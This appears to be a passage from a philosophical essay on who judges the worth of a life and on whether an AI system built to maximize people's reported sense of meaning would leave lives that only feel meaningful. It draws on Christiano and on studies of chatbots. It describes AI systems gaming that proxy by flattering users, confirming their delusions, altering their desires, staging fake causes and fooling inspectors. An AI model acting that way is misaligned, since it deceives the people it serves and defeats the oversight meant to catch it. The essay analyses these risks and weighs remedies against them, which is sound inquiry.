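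Even with good evidence, someone still has to judge worth, and people may reasonably ask who is entitled to do so. Schlegel and Hicks raise a similar question about careers. They think people have to decide for themselves whether journalism is meaningful to them, because modern societies have no agreed guidelines on whether it is meaningful. This is sensible advice about choosing a job, but disagreement about journalism doesn't show that nobody can be wrong about whether it is meaningful, and someone who would hate being a journalist can still think the work worthwhile.

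Wolf's answer to "Who's to say?" is "no one in particular." She doesn't think that she, professional ethicists or any other group has special expertise about which projects are valuable. Anyone can try to answer, and she thinks we will do better if we pool our information and experience. We form our first opinions about what is a waste of time in childhood, and revise them when other people challenge us or we learn about other ways of life. Wolf expects this revision never to end, partly because new kinds of value develop, as in the arts. The question can still have better and worse answers without a final authority, just as some explanations of why the Roman Empire fell are better than others even though nobody has the final word.

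This is a good reason not to treat a panel of trained judges as the final authority. But it is harder to tell whether a change in our values is an improvement than whether a change in our factual beliefs is. When people change their minds about bullfighting or abstract painting, there is no village we can visit to check whether they are right. Wolf's rule of thumb is that almost anything a significant number of people have valued for a long time is probably valuable. This helps somewhat with music and gardening, but it also suggests that bear-baiting was probably valuable, since Londoners enjoyed it for centuries. Wolf admits that her expectation may not hold up.

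Wolf refuses to rank lives on a scale of meaning, yet has a low opinion of stone-rolling. These positions are consistent, because we can judge that some lives have more meaning than others without being able to put all lives in order.

### Picasso, Euclid and three chess players

In Morioka's collection, the philosopher Peter Baumann defends a modest measure of this kind. Picasso's life was presumably more meaningful than the life of a good but lesser painter. Picasso's life is much harder to compare with Euclid's. Calling the two exactly equal doesn't solve the problem, because Euclid's life would then also have to be more meaningful than the lesser painter's, and Baumann finds that comparison just as problematic.

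His solution is that whether two lives are "equally meaningful" depends on how precise we are being. A carpenter can call two shelves equally long when one is a millimeter longer, while a watchmaker comparing two parts may need a finer standard. Picasso's and Euclid's lives were equally meaningful by a rough standard, but Euclid's may have no definite rank by the finer standard we use to compare two painters.

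Baumann points out that this rough equality isn't transitive. If we ignore differences of less than an inch, a 9.5-inch stick is as long as an 8.8-inch stick, and an 8.8-inch stick is as long as an 8-inch stick, but the 9.5-inch stick is longer than the 8-inch stick.

He thinks that "more meaningful" can also fail to be transitive: one life can be more meaningful than a second, and the second more meaningful than a third, without the first being more meaningful than the third. One chess player is deeply absorbed in the game but does little for others. A second is less absorbed but teaches children to play. A third is less absorbed still, but starts a program that uses chess to keep teenagers in troubled neighborhoods off the streets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the players score 9, 7 and 5 for absorption and 1, 2 and 3 for helping others. Suppose also that the more absorbed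 player has the more meaningful life unless the other scores at least 2 points higher for helping others. Then the first life is more meaningful than the second, the second is more meaningful than the third, and the third is more meaningful than the first.

If one life can be more meaningful than a second, the second more meaningful than a third, and the third more meaningful than the first, then no questionnaire or panel of judges could represent the meaning of every life with a single number, because the first life's number would have to be both higher and lower than the third's. Baumann concludes that we can make many particular comparisons but can't rank all lives, and that we should care whether a life is meaningful enough instead of trying to maximize its meaning.

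The chess example makes the doubtful assumption that the third player's program outweighs absorption when we compare him with the first player but not when we compare him with the second. The program helps the same teenagers either way. If how meaningful a life is depends only on what that life contains, each life has its own level of meaning and the circle can't arise. The argument about Picasso and Euclid is more convincing because it doesn't need the chess example's assumption.

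Metz replies that a good theory of meaning could support comparisons that don't vary with our purposes, just as a chemist can find out which of two rocks contains more gold. He accepts that his theory might show only that Picasso and Euclid were "in the same ballpark", well above the lesser painter, which is close to what Baumann allows.

Morioka rejects even modest comparisons when they concern "the heart of meaning in life", his term for what a person asks about when she wonders, "Alas, does my life like this have any meaning at all?" He thinks that only she can answer, that her answer can cover only her actual life up to now, and that it has to be yes or no. She can't compare her life in this respect with anyone else's, or with the life she would have had as a billionaire. If a man who spends his life trimming toenails says his life has great meaning in this sense, Morioka thinks we should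 accept his words and not call them right or wrong. He would say the same if someone like Hitler made the claim, though he adds that we must condemn such a life ethically.

On this view, the second donor's yes would be beyond criticism even though her clinic didn't exist. But Morioka allows that people also talk about meaning in ways that outsiders can assess, so he hasn't shown that nobody else can judge the worth of what she did. And if no answer to his question can be mistaken, it is puzzling that people agonize over it. Perhaps they are deciding whether to affirm their lives, which could be hard even with no fact to get wrong. Still, a donor making that decision would surely want to know whether the clinic existed.

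Metz compares Morioka's question to asking someone whether she has a headache, a sensible question but not the only one worth asking. A father might care more about whether his children's lives have meaning than about whether his own does. His question may be just as heartfelt as Morioka's, but he would have to look at their lives to answer it.

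## Could maximizing reported meaning leave lives that only feel meaningful?

A father who wonders whether his grown children's lives have meaning could look at how they live, but that takes time. Suppose he instead asks an AI system to make their lives more meaningful, and programs it to maximize the totals they report each month on the presence scale. Reported meaning is then a proxy: he can measure it, and he pursues it in place of what he cares about. If every child soon scores the maximum of 35, the system has done what he asked, but he still doesn't know how they spend their days.

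Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a well-known statement of the general worry. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out that trial and error works very well for goals we can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many appeals and keep the ones that work, but no such quick test is available to someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, since it can search through far more strategies than people can. One of his examples is the difference between improving a person's reported life satisfaction and helping that person live a good life.

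Applied to meaning, the argument goes like this:

1. Worth affects what people report about the meaning of their lives only through what they feel and believe.
2. It is possible to raise felt meaning without raising worth.
3. Doing so is often cheaper than raising worth.
4. A powerful system that maximizes reported meaning will take the cheaper route.
5. So such a system will often leave people with lives that feel meaningful but have little worth.

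The example of the two donors with identical letters and different clinics supports the first premise, and the rise in students' scores after they read about rescuing a child supports the second. The third premise is harder to establish. In a passage that a commenter quotes below the essay, Christiano considers an AI system whose goal is to make its sensors show good things happening. It could do this by making the world good or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and he thinks the second will usually be easier because there are "many fewer constraints" on it. A donor's beliefs about a distant clinic are a little like a sensor, because someone can write a convincing letter without providing the nurses, medicine and building that a real clinic needs.

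But deception isn't always easy. To convince a man that he has a loving marriage, a system would have to fool him every day for forty years, and helping him become a better husband might be easier. So the third premise is more plausible for the parts of life that a person can't easily check.

The fourth premise applies only to systems that are good at finding strategies and free to use them. A weak system might never discover how to make lives only feel meaningful, while a strong one might discover that it is even easier to raise the reports without raising the feeling. Another commenter on Christiano's essay imagines a system that reduces reported crime by making the crime report forms longer. The father's system could likewise raise scores by sending the questionnaire only on Friday evenings, or by mentioning to the children how much a low score would upset him.

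### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman reports her feelings accurately and that her felt meaning and the worth of what she does both start at 2 out of 10. The system can devote four units of effort to her. Each unit used for direct stimulation, such as a drug or a stream of flattering messages, adds 2 to felt meaning and nothing to worth. Each unit used for a worthwhile project, such as finding pupils for her to teach, adds 1 to both.

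The last three columns of the table score each outcome under a subjectivism that counts only feeling, a hybrid rule that takes the lower of the numbers for feeling and worth, and a pure objectivism that counts only worth.

| How the system spends its effort | Feeling | Worth | Subjectivism | Hybrid rule | Pure objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All on the project | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
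| Half on each | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All on stimulation | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A system that maximizes her reports will put all its effort into stimulation. Each unit of effort it moves from the project to stimulation adds a point of feeling but forgoes a point of worth. On the hybrid rule and on pure objectivism, her life is then only as meaningful as it was when the system started. The same effort could have produced four points of worth. She could also lose some of the worth she already had if the stimulation took up time she used to spend on other people.

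We could also express a hybrid theory by multiplying the two numbers instead of taking the lower one, and the ranking would be the same (36 for the project and 20 for stimulation). But participants in Prinzing and colleagues' experiments seemed to think that feeling and worth each add meaning independently, and if we add the numbers, both routes come to 12. So someone can care about worth without thinking that stimulation is the worse choice here.

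The two routes coincide when the project raises feeling at least as much per unit of effort as stimulation does. If teaching added 2 to feeling per unit, stimulation would have no advantage, and if teaching added more than 2, a system maximizing her reports would find pupils for her to teach.

Stimulation might also wear off. Suppose the first unit of stimulation adds 2 to the feeling, the second adds 1, the third a half and the fourth a quarter. The system can then raise the feeling to at most 7, and only by putting two or three of its four units into the project. If people quickly got used to flattery, a system that gave no weight to worth would still have a reason to help them do something worthwhile.

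### Four ways to raise the score

The most direct way to raise reported meaning is to change a person's mood. A system could play her cheerful music, remind her of good news or time its questions well. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The "feeling of meaning" vs. "objective meaning"* asks how easily technology could induce the feeling in the brain. Even a perfectly honest system could change her mood this way, because doing so doesn't require lying.

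A system could also change what a person wants, as the gods did with Sisyphus. Imagine a young woman who wants to be a surgeon but will probably fail her exams. The system gradually interests her in collecting virtual stamps, which it can supply without limit, and after a year she sincerely says that she has found her purpose. Teachers and friends change what we want too, and we are often grateful to them. A hybrid theorist can explain the difference by saying that a good teacher leads a student toward something worth loving, while the system led the woman away from it. A subjectivist would need another explanation, perhaps that she would have objected if she had known in advance what the system would do.

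The third route is to inflate someone's beliefs about their own importance. If a bus driver has an amateur theory of gravity, a system can tell him that it rivals Einstein's. This takes almost no effort, and it makes him feel that he matters.

Finally, a system could stage a project or a cause. The man who forged thank-you letters had to write them himself, but an AI system could send letters and photographs to a million donors and answer their questions about individual children. Christiano imagines a similar case in which investors want to use their profits to affect the world, and their advisers end up manipulating them into thinking that they have had an impact. Staging differs from flattery because it gives a person good evidence for her false belief. The bus driver could protect himself by being more skeptical, but a donor with letters, photographs and accounts may be as careful as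 anyone could reasonably expect and still be deceived.

### What chatbots have done so far

The most direct evidence that AI can raise reported meaning comes from a preregistered experiment with 2,922 people by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. They tested four chatbots, each using a strategy from earlier psychological research. One asked people to savor a good experience, another to express gratitude to a friend or relative, and a third to reflect on what gives their lives meaning. The fourth helped them retell their life story as a "hero's journey". Compared with a control chatbot, all four raised reported meaning and life satisfaction, improved people's moods, and reduced anxiety.

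The researchers describe these as short-term increases and warn that the results don't apply to all emotional support from AI. The program for a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026 lists a talk by Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) on what appears to be the same trial, with 2,936 participants, but marks it "withdrawn" without giving a reason. This alone is little reason to doubt the results. Speakers withdraw talks for many reasons, including travel, and a Stanford website lists the working paper without marking it as withdrawn. Independent replication would be more informative.

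The trial supports the second premise, because a conversation can hardly have changed the worth of what people had done with their lives. But the chatbots did not necessarily mislead anyone. The angel in *It's a Wonderful Life* raised George Bailey's felt meaning by showing him the truth. Someone who reflects on the people who depend on her may also be noticing worth that was already there. The hero's journey is more ambiguous. It could help a nurse see how much she has overcome, but it could also make a man who has spent twenty years harassing his neighbors feel that his life is meaningful.

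Less structured conversations can go much further wrong. The newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes people who, after long conversations with chatbots, came to believe they had made scientific breakthroughs, uncovered great conspiracies or acquired supernatural powers. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yuewen Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed users who said they had lost touch with reality in this way. One man in the newsletter article stopped eating and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation. But a person who thinks he has made a great discovery presumably feels, for a while, that his life has a point.

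To find out how common such conversations are, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They found that about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

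In one group of these conversations, users claimed to be prophets or chosen ones, or to have a mystical mission, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The chatbot seldom invented the false belief. More often, the user proposed it and asked for reassurance, the chatbot reassured them, and the user then proposed something grander.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. We can't tell from this how the same people would have rated a franker answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from people who don't.

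A set of experiments avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was set up either to affirm what they had done or not to. People who got the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

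The participants weren't answering questions about meaning, but friendships and family ties plausibly have worth, and the flattery made people less willing to repair them. The stimulation in the invented example only failed to add worth, while Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that some kinds of stimulation could reduce it.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook adopted "meaning" as a goal and ended up maximizing something else. In January 2018, it announced that it would reorder the posts in people's feeds to encourage "meaningful social interactions". This was a reasonable aim, because passively watching videos seemed to do people less good than talking with friends and relatives.

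The company needed something it could count. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a post earned one point for a like, five for a reshare without comment, and thirty for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely people were connected. Before those adjustments, a baby photo with a hundred likes would earn 100 points, while an insult to a politician that drew ten long, angry replies would earn 300.

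Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage and sensation. One Polish party's staff estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80 percent of their total. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't show that the points were a good measure of meaning. The points measured how much people responded, and people often respond most to things they later wish they had ignored.

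Facebook never tried to maximize anything like the presence scale. Its metric didn't depend on whether anyone found the interactions meaningful, so it was a less direct measure of worth than a questionnaire would have been. The case therefore supports the general worry about proxies more than it supports the four premises. Facebook later reduced the weight of some reactions, which also shows that people can notice a bad proxy and correct it.

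### Would anything be lost?

Anyone who thinks meaning is entirely a feeling will say that the woman with 10 for feeling and 2 for worth has done very well. Hauskeller would have to agree, if the woman really experiences her life as meaningful. But other subjectivists can object to some of the four routes. If a donor's central desire is for sick children to recover, a forged letter doesn't satisfy it. Parmer can add that a staged cause gives the donor nothing to benefit. Frankfurt could object that a good mood isn't love. Altering desires is the hardest route for subjectivists to criticize, because the stamp collector loves her stamps and really has them.

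Another reply is that people would notice the emptiness. The cheerful students who counted letters seem to have noticed it, as do people who, in Wolf's phrase, "wake up". Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for and against this reply. In about fifty cases, users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written or coached, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about fifty, users adopted false beliefs that the chatbot supported and acted on them, for example by ending relationships, and most continued to hold those beliefs afterward.

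The two groups probably differ in how quickly they could discover their mistakes. A man who sends an unnatural message to his girlfriend soon gets her reply, but a man who believes the police are watching him can interpret almost anything as confirmation. Users who regretted their beliefs may also have closed the conversation without telling the chatbot. Still, we can't rely on people to notice emptiness if the system gets higher scores by preventing them from noticing. People might even help it, since someone who suspects that her cause is worthless has a reason not to look into it. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that religious believers may resist the truth because they would lose the feeling of meaning along with the belief.

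A more practical objection is that companies don't train chatbots to maximize meaning scores. They train them largely on people's approval of individual answers, and they have a commercial interest in how much people use the chatbots. This is a good reason not to treat the argument as a description of current products. But approval resembles reported meaning in the relevant way, because it also depends on what the user thinks and feels. Selecting answers for approval doesn't always make them more harmful, though. When Sharma and colleagues used a model of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

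A company could also end up maximizing meaning scores gradually, without programming any system to do so. It might start with four well-being chatbots, keep the one that raises reported meaning most, write four variations on it and test those. After fifty rounds, the result could be much the same as if the company had programmed a chatbot to maximize the scores.

The most hopeful reply is that AI could help people do worthwhile things. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* describes a hopeful vision of societies in which AI lets people pursue what they find most meaningful. An AI tutor could help the would-be surgeon pass her exams. In the invented example, if such help doubled what each unit of effort added to the project, four units would bring both feeling and worth to 10. A system that maximized only feeling would have no reason to prefer this outcome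 to the one with 10 for feeling and 2 for worth. If AI made worthwhile projects easier still, the system would choose them.

However, AI could make stimulation cheaper too, and the system's choice depends on which cost falls faster. Some people already seem to get a similar effect from conversation alone. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* reports on a study of public comments about Replika, a companion chatbot, in which some users said it had helped them find existential meaning. Perhaps the chatbot helped some of them think clearly about their lives, but it is also much easier to build than a machine that makes people good at surgery.

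### When AI takes over the work

A separate worry is that AI will do the worthwhile things itself. Philosophy News' *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* describes how AI systems could take over tasks that give people's lives meaning, leaving people without the opportunity to do them. This could happen without anyone maximizing a score or deceiving people. If an AI system diagnosed patients better than their doctor did, the patients would gain, but the doctor would have less to contribute.

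Many philosophers reply that people can find meaning outside paid work. John Danaher thinks work is bad for people on the whole, and that automation could free them for better activities. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, accepts that there are other sources of meaning but doubts that people can simply switch to them. What gives a person's life meaning depends on her history and on the society around her. A translator who has spent thirty years learning the fine distinctions between Russian verbs can take up gardening, but gardening won't use that skill.

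Scripter relies on subjectivist theories, so readers who doubt that objective worth exists can accept his argument. He acknowledges that the argument applies mainly to a period of transition, since a child who grew up without paid work wouldn't have a career to lose.

Questionnaires would probably detect this kind of loss, because the translator knows she has lost her work and would presumably say so. But a system told to restore her score could have her translate documents that nobody will read. She would then be in the same position as the clerk with his timesheets, and her answers would no longer reveal the loss.

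### Limits and disclosure

Designers could limit what the system may do, for example by forbidding it to lie, give people drugs or invent charities. They could also count only the scores people give after being told the relevant facts, so that the system gains nothing by forging a letter. Both remedies work better against some ways of raising scores than others.

| Route | Would limits on the permitted means stop it? | Would the person's score fall once she knew the facts? |
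|---|---|---|
| Changing her mood | Only if they also ruled out harmless ways of cheering people up | Perhaps a little, if she discounted her mood |
| Changing her desires | Not easily, since good advice changes desires too | Probably not, because she now wants what she has |
| Inflating her importance | Partly, since selective praise can mislead without a lie | Probably, if she believed the correction |
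| Staging a cause | Yes, if someone checks that the cause is real | Probably |

Disclosure has to concern the right facts. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. The flattery's influence on the two groups did not differ significantly. So a label that says "written by AI" is unlikely to help the bus driver much. He would need a physicist to tell him what is wrong with his theory.

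Nobody could investigate every cause that a system finds for people, but random checks might be enough. In the invented example, suppose a staged cause leads to a reported score of 10 and a real project to a score of 6. If inspectors check one case in a hundred and deduct a penalty for each fake they find, staging still scores higher on average unless the penalty is more than 400 points. If they check one case in ten, the penalty only has to be more than 40. This assumes that the inspectors recognize every fake they check, but a system that could fool donors might learn to fool inspectors too.

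Christiano expects people to manage such problems for a while by improving their proxies and restricting manipulation, until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to keep up. But in the comments he says that most plausible ways of corrupting a measurement would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognize. In 2019 he thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

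Asking for less than the maximum doesn't fully solve the problem. If the father told his system to stop at a score of 6, it could reach that score with two units of stimulation or four units of the project. A system that also saved effort would still choose stimulation.

Designers could instead build worth into the target by rewarding the lower of two numbers, the person's own score and an outside judge's rating of what she does. In the invented example, the system would then choose the project. But the judge's rating is another proxy, and someone has to decide what the judge should look for. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgments for theirs risks disempowering them, even with good intentions. By their standard, the crossword lover isn't disempowered if he is following his own values, and a system would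 respect his choice by leaving him alone. If it tried to interest him in something better, it would be acting on somebody's view of what is worthwhile. Wolf can leave open which view is right, but a designer who wants the system to maximize worth has to choose one.
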